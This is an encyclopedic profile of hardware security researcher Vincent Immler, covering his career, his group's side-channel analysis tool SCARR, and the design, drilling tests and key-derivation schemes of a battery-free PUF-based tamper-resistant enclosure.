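# Vincent Immler: hardware security research and its use in AI chip governance

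## Education, posts and the research group at Oregon State

Vincent Immler is a security researcher and engineer who works as an assistant professor at Oregon State University in Corvallis. He works on hardware security, the protection of electronic devices against attackers who have physical access to them, and his best-known work is a battery-free enclosure that protects a circuit board against tampering. Such attackers can drill into a device, place a fine probe on its wiring, or record how much current it draws while it handles a secret key. Encryption alone is not enough to stop them, because the key has to be somewhere inside the device, where they can look for it.

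In a talk at Oregon State, Immler (2021) attributed the difficulty of protecting chips against every known physical attack at once to economics as much as physics. Chip manufacturing is a global business with dependencies that nobody can easily change, so designers can hardly start from scratch. Each new generation of chips costs more to make, but Immler said the cost of breaking them has stayed largely the same, as have their basic physical properties. Even partial countermeasures are expensive and slow to develop, which is hardest on products that sell in small numbers. The talk's abstract gives no figures for the cost of attacks, so that claim is best read as a practitioner's judgement.

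A hardware security module, or HSM, is a protected device that stores cryptographic keys and computes with them internally, so the keys never have to leave it. Banks use HSMs to process card payments. When an HSM detects a break-in, it usually responds with zeroization, the rapid erasure of its keys and other secrets before the intruder can reach them.

Some attacks never trigger that response because they don't disturb the casing. A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing. In a side-channel attack, someone records these variations over many encryptions and uses statistics to recover the key. Fault injection is more intrusive. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, define it as the study of how systems behave under unusual stress. An attacker might briefly lower the supply voltage, timing the dip so that the processor skips a security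 check.

The last term, physical unclonable function (PUF), refers to a physical object used as a defence. Manufacturing leaves random variations in the object that are too small and too numerous for anyone to copy. A circuit measures those variations and turns them into a key each time the device starts up. Because the key isn't stored, a thief who opens the device while it is switched off won't find it in memory.

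### Career

According to his personal website, Immler earned a bachelor's degree in IT security at Ruhr University Bochum in 2010 and a master's in the same subject in 2013. His Oregon State University page gives the same years. The earliest paper in his publication list on the bibliographic site csauthors.net is *Breaking Hitag 2 Revisited* (2012), about a cipher used in car immobilisers. He wrote it alone, before finishing his master's degree.

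Both biographies also list ESCRYPT, which specialises in security for embedded devices, and IBM's research and development arm among his past employers, but neither gives dates or job titles for these jobs. The posts that Immler does date run without a break from October 2013, so he probably held both jobs while he was a student in Bochum or in the months just after.

From October 2013 to March 2019 he was a security researcher at Fraunhofer AISEC, an applied research institute in Garching near Munich. He did research and development for industry there while studying for a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich. The enclosure dates from this period, and the paper that introduced it won the best paper award at the 2018 IEEE International Symposium on Hardware Oriented Security and Trust. He also worked on attacks during these years. In 2014 he and Amir Moradi published a paper on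 two flaws that weaken side-channel protection on FPGAs, chips whose logic a customer can configure after manufacture. *Your Rails Cannot Hide From Localized EM*, written with Robert Specht and Florian Unterstein in 2017, examined dual-rail logic, a countermeasure in which every bit travels on a pair of complementary wires so that the total power use reveals nothing. It showed that a measuring coil close enough to the chip can pick up differences between the wires that a reading of total power would average out. By 2019 Immler had also co-authored a side-channel analysis of a PUF, the type of component he was proposing as a defence.

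Immler's doctoral dissertation, *Higher-Order Alphabet Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), is 225 pages long and covers a physical unclonable function (PUF) whose measurements yield symbols with more than two possible values. Georg Sigl supervised it and examined it with Christoph Kutter. Immler submitted it on 4 April 2019 and took the oral examination on 29 November, and the university published it two weeks later.

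In April 2019, Immler joined the Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector (ZITiS), a German government agency that serves the police and the intelligence services, as a subject matter expert in cryptanalysis. On his website, he describes the work as cryptanalysis and digital forensics (recovering evidence from electronic devices). The job in a sense reversed his earlier role, because an investigator with a locked phone faces much the same task as the attacker whom an HSM's designer tries to keep out. After his 2019 papers, csauthors.net lists one on PUFs in 2020 and then nothing until 2023.

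Immler dates the start of his Oregon State post to December 2021, the month his job at ZITiS ended. The university's announcement of his talk on 28 September 2021 already gives his title as assistant professor, but the biography in it describes him as "incoming", so he had been appointed but had not yet started. According to the announcement, he was also about to chair a NATO workshop on anti-tamper protective systems, which suggests that military users were taking an interest in the enclosure work within three years of the award.

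### Teaching and students

At Oregon State, Immler taught a course called Physical Attacks and Countermeasures in the winter terms of 2022, 2023 and 2024, and an introduction to computer networks in the springs of 2022 and 2023. Immler lists ten advisees: two doctoral students, four master's students and four undergraduates. The newest entries date from winter 2024, when four of the ten were still active, so the list shows the group as it was almost three years ago. In October 2026, the Oregon State page still carried the notice "Not Accepting New Students", with no reason given.

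Students wrote much of the group's published work. Stanislav Lyakhov, a master's student, is the first author of its 2023 paper. Two undergraduates, Jonah Bosland and Stefan Ene, are listed first on the 2024 paper. Both joined in the summer of 2023, and the journal received their manuscript that October. Gabriel Cojocaru, a doctoral student, is the first author of a 2025 paper.

### Voltage glitches

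The 2023 paper is about fault injection. A voltage glitch is a short disturbance of a chip's power supply, and for a long time the typical glitch was an abrupt drop. An earlier paper by other researchers, *Shaping the Glitch*, replaced the drop with waveforms of any shape, produced with cheap off-the-shelf equipment. The researchers used the technique to extract the internal software of six microcontrollers from STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments and Renesas. The most demanding attack took over a million glitches. If the shape of a glitch can decide whether an attack works, a laboratory that tests only one shape may pass a chip that would fail under another.

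Lyakhov and Immler (2023) studied waveform generation itself in *Analysis of Arbitrary Waveform Generation for Voltage Glitches*, which they presented at the Workshop on Fault Detection and Tolerance in Cryptography (FDTC). The organisers placed it in a session on analysis and tools, beside a talk on a low-cost device for causing faults with electromagnetic pulses (FDTC, *Presentation Slides*, 2023). The price and precision of such equipment determine who can mount an attack, and so how strong a product's protection has to be.

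### Faster side-channel testing

The group's most fully documented study is Bosland, Ene and colleagues (2024), *High-Performance Design Patterns and File Formats for Side-Channel Analysis*, which Immler co-wrote with the two undergraduates and Peter Baumgartner, an independent researcher in Munich. It concerns the laboratories that test products before sale. Security standards such as Common Criteria require manufacturers to show that attackers cannot easily extract keys from their devices. Laboratories check this by recording traces, each of which captures a chip's power use or emissions during one operation. Testers repeat the recordings at different spots on the chip and with different equipment and inputs, which can produce terabytes of data.

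Their next step depends on how much time they have. Quick tests detect whether the traces depend on the secret data, but they can miss leakage that a stronger method would exploit. The stronger methods try to recover the key itself and take far longer. The best assurance therefore comes from running as many demanding tests as possible, but storage and processing time limit that number. Bosland and colleagues wanted to know how much of this limit was due to the software.

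They studied four standard analyses. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the variation in the traces explained by the processed data with the remaining variation. Test vector leakage assessment (TVLA) checks for a statistical difference between two sets of traces. The other two are used to recover the key. Correlation power analysis (CPA) predicts the power use for every possible value of a key byte and identifies the prediction that best matches the recordings. Mutual information analysis (MIA) uses a more general measure of dependence, which it builds from histograms.

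After Bosland and colleagues tuned their code, three of the four analyses were limited by how fast they could get data, although specialists had tended to treat this work as a problem of arithmetic. TVLA was limited mainly by the disk, CPA mainly by the computer's memory, and SNR by both. Only MIA was limited by the number of processor cores. Existing tools also wasted processor capacity. A modern processor predicts which branch of a program will come next and starts on it early, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. In SCARED, an open-source tool from the company eShard, this kind of waste took up 50.9% of the processor's capacity during CPA.

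The group's own program, SCARR, cut the figure to 0.7%. It stores the traces in Zarr, a format that splits large tables of numbers into separately compressed blocks, and it fetches the next block while still computing on the current one. For the main comparison, the team recorded 100,000 power traces of 70,000 samples each from a small microcontroller running the AES cipher. Zarr compressed the data from 14.0 to 7.2 gibibytes. The run-times below are for one byte of the key on a laptop and include LASCAR, a tool from the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, as a further comparison. For MIA, the team used only the first 5,000 samples of each trace to keep the run-times manageable.

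| Analysis | LASCAR | SCARED | SCARED, compressed data | SCARR | SCARR, compressed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 24 s | 26 s | 166 s | 13 s | 13 s |
| TVLA | 20 s | 15 s | 115 s | 8.5 s | 7.6 s |
| CPA | about 30 min | 81 s | 232 s | 35 s | 34 s |
| MIA | not available | 56 s | 57 s | 33 s | 30 s |

As the last two columns show, compressed data surprisingly did not slow SCARR down and often made it slightly faster, because smaller files reduce the load on the disk and memory, which were the bottleneck. Decompression takes computing time, and in SCARED compressed data badly slowed three of the four analyses.

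The authors claim an advantage of "about a factor of two", which is fair for this table, but the gain varies with the task. When they attacked all 16 bytes of the key with MIA, SCARR took 505 seconds and SCARED 646, a gain of less than a third. When they used only every second trace, SCARR and LASCAR were nearly level on SNR, at 18 and 19 seconds. On a large simulated data set with heavy noise, compression saved only 4.1% of the space, although SCARR still beat the other tools. The comparison covers open-source programs running on CPUs, without GPUs, and the authors call SCARR a proof of concept. Reviewers for the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which publishes the journal, also checked the code. The archive entry, IACR's *High-Performance Design Patterns and File Formats for Side-Channel Analysis* (2024), gives their rating as "Functional", the one the team had applied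 for. This rating certifies that the software works, but not that anyone independently reproduced the timings.

Larger machines were not always faster. A server able to run 224 threads at once took 28 seconds for the SNR analysis that the laptop finished in 13, because its disk connection was slower and its four processors had to access one another's memory. For MIA on all 16 key bytes, which benefits from more cores, the server took 40 seconds and the laptop took 505. A laboratory that doesn't know which of these limits affects its work can easily spend money on the wrong component.

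Evaluators often measure a device's security by the number of traces an attacker needs to recover the key. Bosland and colleagues object that this number leaves out the time and energy it takes to process each trace, so an attack that needs fewer traces may lose to a cruder one that runs faster. They argue that more efficient processing can therefore change how secure a product is judged to be. Attackers can benefit as well as laboratories, since anyone can download SCARR for free. But doubling the speed would rarely make an impossible attack practical. It helps a laboratory more, because the laboratory can run about twice as many tests before its deadline.

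### Random numbers, and the latest papers

The group moved from testing defences to building a component for them in Cojocaru and Immler (2025), *Ultra-Compact and High-Throughput True Random Number Generator for FPGAs*. A true random number generator turns an unpredictable physical process in a chip into random bits. Like a PUF, it relies on physical randomness, but its output must never become predictable, whereas a PUF has to give the same answer every time. Secure devices need random bits for fresh keys, and some side-channel countermeasures use many of them to disguise the data being processed.

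Speed and size are the usual problems for random number generators on FPGAs. *DH-TRNG* (2025), a paper by other researchers on a competing design, argues that existing generators for these chips are too slow and use too much area and energy. It reports speeds of 670 and 620 megabits per second on two FPGA models. Cojocaru and Immler also aimed for high speed and small size, according to their paper's title, and presented their design at the *ACM Great Lakes Symposium on VLSI 2025* in New Orleans that summer.

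In May 2026, the publication list *Vincent Immler* on the site rankdblp had 27 entries, counting preprints and extended versions separately, with none from 2026. Its only other entry from 2025 is a paper on AI hardware that Immler wrote with nine co-authors.

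## How the battery-free enclosure works and how it was tested

Immler and his colleagues at Fraunhofer AISEC designed their enclosure to replace the battery-backed kind that had protected HSMs for decades. In the older design, a mesh of fine conductive tracks surrounds the electronics, and a battery-powered circuit checks the mesh continuously, even while the device is unplugged. If a drill breaks a track, the circuit erases the keys.

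### Enclosures that need a battery

Manufacturers publish little about these products. Johannes Obermaier, a colleague of Immler's, was also writing a dissertation on enclosures. He learned how some of the products work by taking apart modules from an online marketplace, according to the description of his talk at a hacker camp (CCC, *Physical Unclonable Functions*, 2019). Obermaier and Immler (2018) assessed several designs in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) described the two they had examined most closely, from IBM and HP.

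IBM's 4765, a card for the company's mainframes, sits in an envelope made by the materials company Gore. The envelope is a flexible polymer sheet with conductive tracks on four layers. The tracks on one layer cover the gaps in another, so no straight path leads through the sheet. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 300 µm (0.3 mm) apart. Opaque resin covers the envelope, and the layers separate so easily that anyone who peels them apart destroys the tracks. A battery-powered circuit monitors the tracks' electrical resistance.

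The card erases its most important secrets within microseconds of detecting an intrusion, according to IBM's security policy for the module (2012). Other memory chips lose their contents more slowly, but by then the keys needed to decrypt that data are gone. Extreme temperatures and voltages also trigger erasure. Memory that holds the same bits for years can retain a physical trace of them, so the chip periodically inverts its stored bits.

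HP's Atalla module is much simpler. It has two covers, tightened together so that prying them apart releases the pressure on the circuit board and opens several connections. The tracks in the covers are 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart, and form a single loop. Ten batteries power the monitoring circuit. One version of the module is nevertheless validated at level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, and another at level 4, the highest. The only difference Immler and colleagues could find between the two is that the level 4 version also erases its keys outside a set temperature range. IBM's card is also validated at level 4, so modules with the same validation level can have meshes of very different fineness.

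The battery causes most of the practical trouble. If it runs flat, the keys are lost. The manufacturer has to arm the circuit at the factory, so heat, cold and vibration during transport can set off a false alarm. Such modules therefore usually travel by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specified the 4765 for operation between +10 and +35 °C. The later 4769 has an only slightly wider range of +5 to +40 °C, and its manual (IBM, 2021) also sets limits for storage and shipping. In *PUF-basierter Tamperschutz für Cyber Physical Systems*, a short German summary of their project, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues concluded that battery-backed modules are suitable only for stationary use in controlled surroundings.

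Obermaier and Immler also objected to batteries on security grounds. A battery that has to last for years can only power a circuit that uses very little energy, and such a circuit can't measure sensitively enough to catch a skilled intruder. The circuit that the team later built for its own cover draws about 0.6 watts, far more than a small battery could supply for the life of a product. The two researchers argued that the field should put more effort into enclosures based on tamper-evident PUFs, in which physical damage changes the measured variations and so spoils the key.

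### From B-TREPID to the 2019 cover

The team's first enclosure of this kind was B-TREPID, short for "batteryless tamper-resistant envelope with a PUF and integrity detection". *B-TREPID* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) describes an envelope with a fine mesh of electrodes and a circuit inside. The circuit checks the mesh for breaks, measures its capacitances and derives a key from them to decrypt the device's firmware. The paper won the award at the 2018 symposium. Martin König of Fraunhofer EMFT, a sister institute for microsystems, was one of its five authors.

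*IEEE Spectrum* called the invention the "Unhackable Envelope", according to Security Boulevard's *Hardware Envelope, A Secure Conveyance* (2018). In the slides for an August 2019 talk about the next version, Immler and colleagues called their work "only a tiny step" towards enclosures without a battery.

That next version came from Fraunhofer AISEC, the Technical University of Munich and DSO National Laboratories in Singapore. B-TREPID had needed a customised manufacturing process, which leaves a buyer dependent on one supplier. For the 2019 design, the team used ordinary flexible circuit boards, which many factories already make, and replaced the envelope with two covers, one above the circuit board and one below. They also added a second way of measuring capacitance and ran a larger set of tests. The switch gave them less control over the materials: the copper on a standard flexible board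 is comparatively easy to repair, while Gore's tracks crumble when someone tries to work on them.

### Inside the cover

The cover is 243 µm thick and has five conductive layers. The second layer from the outside holds the transmit electrodes, which carry a test signal, and the third holds the receive electrodes, which pick it up. A 12 µm plastic film separates these two layers. Grounded copper shields on both sides of the pair keep out interference, and the innermost layer contains the wiring to the measurement circuit.

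Each electrode is a long track folded back and forth. The tracks are 100 µm wide and 100 µm apart. A hole 300 µm across spans two tracks and the gap between them, so the drill cuts at least one transmit and one receive electrode wherever it lands. Some manufacturers can make tracks as narrow as 25 µm, which would detect smaller drills, but the team chose 100 µm because finer tracks mean more defective covers and higher costs.

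The 16 electrodes of each type cross to form a grid of 16 × 16 = 256 sensor nodes. Each node combines about 1,800 track crossings. At each crossing, the two pieces of copper act as a small capacitor, which stores electric charge. Etching never leaves two edges or surfaces exactly alike, so the capacitance of each node differs slightly from the design value. The key is derived from these differences.

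They are also tiny. A node has a capacitance of about 50 picofarads, and the differences that matter are within 132 femtofarads either way, which is less than 0.3% of the total. To isolate them, the circuit drives two neighbouring transmit electrodes with the same 33.3 kHz sine wave, but inverts one of the two signals. If the two nodes have capacitances C and C + ΔC, the current I that reaches the receive electrode is

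$$I = j\omega V C - j\omega V\,(C + \Delta C) = -j\omega V\,\Delta C$$

where V is the amplitude of the signal, ω its angular frequency and j the imaginary unit, which marks a shift of a quarter cycle. The large common part cancels inside the cover itself, before any amplifier can distort it. The strength of the remaining current gives the size of the difference, and its phase gives the sign. Because the transmit electrodes work in pairs, the 256 nodes yield 128 of these differential values.

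A clever repair might affect both halves of a pair equally and barely change the difference between them. The circuit therefore also measures absolute capacitance by driving one transmit electrode alone with a weaker signal. This measurement isn't used for the key, because most of it is the same in every cover, but it shows when a node has lost part of its area.

The third check is the simplest. Both ends of every electrode lead back to the circuit. To test a transmit electrode, the circuit puts a voltage on one end. If the voltage does not appear at the other end, the track is broken, and if it appears on another electrode, there is a short circuit. The circuit tests the receive electrodes with a small current instead. This check is much faster than a capacitance measurement, so it is useful against someone who tries to break in quickly while the device is running.

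### From the factory to an attack in the field

Enrolment begins after assembly, when the manufacturer checks that the mesh has no breaks or shorts, since a defective electrode would leave part of the surface out of the key. The measurement circuit then reads the capacitances and derives a key from them. The device uses this key to encrypt and authenticate its sensitive data, which can then stay in ordinary permanent memory. It discards the key and keeps only helper data, which lets it recover the same key from later, slightly noisy measurements.

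From then on the device can be switched off, even during shipping or storage, because it has no alarm that needs power. An attacker can drill into the unpowered device without triggering an erasure, but the hole permanently changes the capacitances. The device can then no longer derive the right key, so the data stays encrypted and the legitimate owner is locked out too. A battery-backed module, by contrast, has to detect the intrusion and react in time.

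When the device powers on, a microcontroller under the cover starts sending two "heartbeat" signals to the host system, the main electronics that the cover protects. It checks the mesh for breaks and shorts, then measures the differential capacitances. Measuring the whole cover once takes about 38 milliseconds. At start-up the circuit does this ten times, which takes 384 milliseconds and cuts the average noise from 1.7 to about 0.5 femtofarads. If the resulting key is correct, the microcontroller can decrypt the host's firmware or other secrets. It never sends the key itself to the host, so malicious software there can't simply copy it.

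While the device is running, its memory holds decrypted data, and a spoiled key would come too late to protect it. The circuit therefore keeps alternating between integrity checks and capacitance measurements. It raises an alarm if

- any electrode is broken or shorted;
- a differential value drifts too far from its value at start-up, or changes too fast between two measurements;
- an absolute value deviates from the average of all nodes by more than a set margin, for which the tests suggested 15%.

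An alarm triggers zeroization and stops the heartbeats. The host also watches for missing heartbeats, so an attacker gains nothing by silencing the microcontroller. The design assumes that the device has enough stored energy to finish zeroization if someone cuts the power. The cover doesn't supply this energy, so the device's designers must provide it. Immler and colleagues also suggest blowing fuses to disable a device permanently after an attack.

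### What kind of attacker the team assumed

The team considered attackers who make a hole at least 300 µm across. Security requirements from the payment card industry imply the same figure, and no commercial enclosure that the team knew of had a mesh finer than needed to detect such a hole. The limits of available tools also support this minimum. Typical probing needles have shafts about 500 µm thick. Drills as thin as 100 µm are easy to buy, but a drill can usually cut only about 15 times as deep as it is wide. A 300 µm drill would therefore reach about 4.5 mm into the device, while the circuit board is 7.4 mm below the cover's surface. The team estimated that an attacker would need a drill at least 500 µm wide to reach the board.

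The model doesn't cover smaller holes, but a 0.2 mm hole is certain to break at least one electrode. Whether a 0.1 mm hole breaks one depends on where the drill lands. Immler and colleagues ruled out laser drilling as impractical because lasers tend to make cone-shaped holes, and they said chemical solvents were beyond their expertise.

Their biggest omission is an attack that removes the cover instead of piercing it. They considered this impractical because glue, screws and a special seam would hold the covers on, and a finished product would be filled with resin. They may well be right, but the test devices had no resin, and the paper leaves the seam out of its scope. The drilling tests therefore don't show that a cover can't be removed intact.

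Immler and colleagues said they aimed for a physical security level comparable to FIPS 140-2 level 3, but they reported no certification. They pointed out that certification doesn't require a device to be unbreakable. Evaluators score how much skill, time and equipment a successful attack takes, and making a hole in the enclosure doesn't by itself count as a successful attack.

### Measurements on 115 covers

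A PUF works only if the devices differ from one another by more than the measurement noise. To check this, the team measured 115 top covers, each 140 mm square, with the same circuit in a temperature-controlled room. They read each cover at least 100 times and averaged the results. They also measured several covers with a second circuit board and got nearly identical values, so the differences came from the covers, not the electronics.

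The differential values had a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads across all covers, about 17 times the noise of a single measurement. The variation was fairly even across the surface, which matters because an attacker would otherwise drill where the covers differ least. Two nodes varied unusually little because the irregular shape of the cover had pushed their values to the edge of the measuring range. The team planned to correct this in the next revision.

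### Drilling and repairs

The team used a hobbyist's rotary tool mounted on a drill stand to test seven attack scenarios. They switched off the check for breaks in the mesh, which would have caught every unrepaired hole immediately, so that they could test the capacitance measurements alone. A differential value counted as lost if it had moved out of the interval recorded at enrolment, which was about 6.6 femtofarads wide.

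| Attack | Electrodes cut | Effect on the 128 differential values |
|---|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole near the start of a transmit electrode | 1 transmit, 1 receive | All but one lost |
| One 0.3 mm hole at the middle of a transmit electrode | 1 transmit, 1 receive | 47 lost |
| Two 0.3 mm holes | 2 transmit, 1 receive | Almost all lost |
| One 0.33 mm hole through two receive electrodes | 1 transmit, 2 receive | Severe shift in all values |
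| First hole widened to 0.33 mm to cut both halves of a transmit pair | 2 transmit, 1 receive | Smaller shift, still clearly visible |
| One 5 mm hole, repaired | 2 transmit, 2 receive | 18 lost |
| One 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 1 transmit, 1 receive | 8 lost |

A small hole affects many values because the nodes share electrodes. A cut transmit electrode disturbs its pair's values at all 16 receive electrodes, and a cut receive electrode disturbs one value in each of the eight transmit pairs. One value belongs to both groups, so a 0.3 mm hole should disturb at least 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 values. The loose ends of the cut tracks also affect the grounding, which can shift most of the other values.

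The widened hole tested the weakness of the differential method by cutting both halves of the transmit pair at the same place. Much of the damage's effect on the measurement cancelled out, and the shift in that pair's values fell from more than 132 femtofarads to about 53. The absolute measurement still clearly showed the attack.

Repairs were a more serious threat. For the 5 mm hole, the team reconnected the cut electrodes with ultra-thin copper wire and held an electromagnetic probe over the chip below, as an attacker would for a side-channel attack. This was easier than a real attack because the chip was already open, no heatsink was in the way, and the team repaired the inner electrodes before mounting the cover, which a real attacker couldn't do. Even so, 18 values were lost, more than the planned error correction could restore.

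The repaired 0.3 mm hole left only eight values wrong. The team had chosen the spot using their knowledge of that cover's values, which an outsider wouldn't have. But they conceded that in both repaired cases, an attacker who managed to obtain the remaining measurements could feasibly compute the missing part of the key. The margin for detection was also small, since temperature alone can make as many as three to five values wrong. In both cases, the absolute measurement still showed a change large enough to raise an alarm.

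The results are good evidence that a drill hole without a repair destroys the key, but weaker evidence about repairs. The paper reports one example of each scenario, mostly on a fresh cover, so it gives no detection rate. The designers did the repairs themselves, and some of their attempts failed before they got the result they wanted. Someone who specialises in such repairs might do better.

### X-rays and attacks the team could not try

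An attacker might also try to learn the capacitances without touching the cover, so the team X-rayed one with a machine made for inspecting circuit boards. The images showed the mesh clearly through the copper shield, in two and three dimensions, but did not reveal the capacitance values. To work those out, an attacker would have to measure the rough edges at some 1,800 crossings for each node, and the small measurement errors would add up. A machine that produces sharper images might show more.

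They could only discuss some other attacks. In what they called a "Frankenstein" attack, someone cuts a piece from one cover to patch a hole in another. They never tried it because their laser couldn't cut the material, but they expected the patch to be detectable, since covers from two manufacturers, and even from different batches, had noticeably different values. They also thought tapping the electrodes with a fine probe would be difficult, because the best probes add more than 20 femtofarads, about three times the width of an interval. They were still building a circuit to test that idea.

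### Heat, cold and ageing

A battery-free enclosure is an improvement only if ordinary weather doesn't change the key, so the team put one circuit board and three covers through a temperature cycle from −20 to +60 °C. The absolute values rose and fell with the temperature, closely enough that the cover could serve as a rough thermometer. The differential values drifted much less. After the team subtracted each group's average, the largest drift in a representative group was under 1.7 femtofarads, about a quarter of an interval.

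The tested temperature range is far wider than the one IBM specified for the 4765, but only three covers were tested in a laboratory chamber, which is much less evidence than a manufacturer's specification for a finished product would rest on. The German summary gives the same range and mentions tests on more than 150 foils in all, but doesn't include the number tested in the chamber.

To simulate ageing, the team repeatedly dried covers at 110 °C and then exposed them to 90 °C at 85% humidity. Most values returned to within about 0.4 femtofarads of where they started. The exceptions were in the flaps, where the cover bends down around the edges. Nothing held the flaps in place during the test, and the team attributed the exceptions to mechanical stress from the expanding material. Resin should prevent this stress in a finished device. The team left the measurement circuit out of the ageing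 test because they intended to replace it with a purpose-built chip.

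## How the key is derived, and the limits of the design

The cover's key must stay the same despite noise, heat and cold, but it must be unrecoverable once someone has drilled a hole. Noise, temperature and drilling all shift the capacitances slightly from the values recorded at the factory. Every PUF needs error correction because no two measurements agree exactly, but here it may also correct the changes caused by drilling and so recover the key. Immler's dissertation addresses this conflict. It describes a PUF for an "access denial system", Immler's term for a security enclosure, and covers how the key is derived from the physical structure.

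### From capacitances to symbols

Temperature moves the 16 values of a transmit pair by nearly the same amount, so the microcontroller first subtracts their average from each. This also removes part of the effect of an attack. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, reanalysed the data from the 2019 covers. A drill hole had widened the spread of the values by more than 40 femtofarads before the subtraction but by only about 10 afterwards, which was still well above the effect of temperature.

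The next step, quantization, divides the range of possible values into intervals and gives each interval a symbol, such as a letter. If all intervals are equally wide, their width is

$$Q = 2\,y\,\sigma_N$$

where σ_N is the standard deviation of the noise and y a safety factor that the designer chooses. With y = 3.29, noise carries a value out of its interval about once in a thousand measurements. That sounds rare, but with 128 values, roughly one start in eight would produce at least one wrong symbol.

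At enrolment, the device also stores the distance of each value from the centre of its interval. It subtracts this offset from every later measurement, so that noise has equal room on both sides. Without the offset, noise would keep changing the symbol of a value close to a boundary. The offsets are part of the helper data, so an attacker should be able to learn as little as possible about the key from them.

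This requirement affects the choice of intervals. The values follow a bell curve, so a designer who wants every symbol to be equally likely has to make the intervals narrow in the middle and wide at the edges. An earlier tamper-evident PUF, a randomised coating on a chip, used such intervals. Immler, Hennig and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Aspects of Quantization and Tamper-Sensitivity for Physically Obfuscated Keys*, showed that that PUF's offsets leak a good deal of the key. For example, an offset too large for a narrow interval must belong to a wide one. The wide intervals also let an attacker shift a value a long way without changing its symbol.

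Immler therefore preferred intervals of equal width. They are equally sensitive everywhere, their offsets reveal very little, and the designer doesn't need to know the exact shape of the bell curve, which is hard to establish for products made in small numbers. However, the middle symbols occur more often than the outer ones, so an attacker can guess them more easily.

### Why bits can hide the damage

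Most error-correcting codes for PUFs work on bits, so a designer must first convert the symbols to bits. The usual choice is a Gray code, in which neighbouring intervals differ by a single bit, so that a small drift causes only a small error. But a large shift can also change just one bit. With 16 intervals, the first might be 0000 and the last 1000. Damage that moves a value across the entire range then flips one bit, which the error-correcting code corrects without revealing the damage.

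In *Variable-Length Bit Mapping and Error-Correcting Codes for Higher-Order Alphabet PUFs* (2018), the extended version of a 2017 conference paper, Immler, Hiller and colleagues tried to deal with the unequal frequencies by giving common symbols short bit strings and rare symbols longer ones. They also used a code that can repair one inserted, deleted or altered bit. This scheme has the same weakness. In a version with 12 intervals, inserting a single bit turns 000 into 1000, although the two strings belong to intervals six steps apart.

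In *New Insights to Key Derivation for Tamper-Evident Physical Unclonable Functions*, Immler and Uppund (2019) pointed out this problem, which contradicted what Immler and his co-authors had claimed for the 2017 scheme. They proposed a measure called tamper-sensitivity, which gives the size of the shift that a scheme misses or detects as a multiple of the measurement noise. The worst case for the defender is the largest shift that still yields the correct key.

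Their own scheme keeps the symbols and corrects a value only if it has moved to a neighbouring interval. Suppose a value belongs in interval 5. The code protects only the remainder after division by three, which is 2. If noise moves the value to interval 6, the remainder becomes 0. The decoder gets the correct remainder, 2, from the helper data, treats the change as a move up by one, and restores the 5. If an attack moves the value to interval 7, the remainder becomes 1. The decoder treats this as a move down by one and changes the 7 to an 8, which produces a wrong key, as intended.

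The two researchers compared the schemes using the published statistics of the coating PUF. The coating PUF's ratio of natural variation to noise is about 18, close to the cover's 17 for a single measurement, so the results are a reasonable guide to the cover. But the comparison assumes purely random noise, without temperature drift. The table shows one version of each scheme, with shifts expressed as multiples of the noise.

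| Scheme | Secret bits | Chance of failure per start | Largest missed shift, one value | Largest missed shift, all 128 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width, no code | 267 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 | 692 |
| Equal width, Gray code | 265 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 116 | 1,577 |
| Equal width, variable-length strings | 276 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 65 | 693 |
| Equal probability, Gray code | 320 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 112 | 2,994 |
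| Equal width, neighbours only | 319 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.3 | 395 |

The figure of 319 bits is the min-entropy left after allowing for what error correction can reveal. Min-entropy is a cautious measure based on the attacker's best single guess. Each of the 128 values contributes 3.4325 bits, for a total of 439. The code can correct ten errors in blocks of six bits, but this requires 20 blocks of helper data. An attacker who reads them learns up to 20 × 6 = 120 bits, which leaves 319 of the original 439.

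Immler and Uppund claim over 21% more secret bits than earlier schemes with equal-width intervals. This matches the difference between the Gray code's 265 bits and the 321 bits from one version of their scheme. The gain over the variable-length strings is only 16%, and the variable-length strings were far more reliable. The 319-bit and 321-bit versions also fail to meet the paper's target of less than one failure in a million starts. The only version that meets it yields 273 bits. Since each further correctable error reduces the yield by 12 bits, a setting in between would probably meet the target with about 300. The equal-probability scheme yields just as many secret bits, but only because its total doesn't account for what the offsets reveal. The improvement in tamper-sensitivity is much clearer. The largest shift in a single value that the new code fails to detect is about a tenth of the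 largest that the variable-length scheme fails to detect.

The two researchers considered a simpler remedy, which was to correct all errors first and then reject the result if any error was suspiciously large. For most of the older codes, this would interfere with normal error correction. The device would also have to reconstruct the valid key before deciding to discard it, which would give an attacker a chance to intercept it.

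### How many bits the cover holds

In the paper on the 2019 cover, Immler and colleagues first estimated the key material from a model. If a node's capacitance varies with a standard deviation σ and the circuit can distinguish steps of size Δ, the entropy in bits is

$$H = \log_2\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\sqrt{2\pi e}\right)$$

With σ = 7.7 femtofarads and Δ = 1 femtofarad, a node gives about 5 bits. Subtracting one node's value from another's increases the standard deviation by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit per value but halves the number of values from 256 to 128. The theoretical total is 128 × 5.5 = 704 bits.

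Both inputs were wrong for the finished cover. The team wrote that 7.7 femtofarads closely matched the measured variation, but that figure implies a variation of about 11 femtofarads for the difference between two nodes, and they measured 29.6. A step of 1 femtofarad is smaller than the noise of a single measurement, so it is far too fine for a reliable key. The two errors largely cancel out, because the larger variation adds about 1.4 bits per value and the wider intervals needed in practice remove about 1.8.

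| Assumptions | Bits per value | Bits for 128 values |
|---|---|---|
| Model, steps of 1 fF | 5.5 | 704 |
| Measured variation, 3.4 fF intervals, room temperature | 5.2 | 665 |
| Measured variation, 6.6 fF intervals to allow for temperature | 4.18 | 535 |
| The same intervals, min-entropy | 3.46 | 443 |

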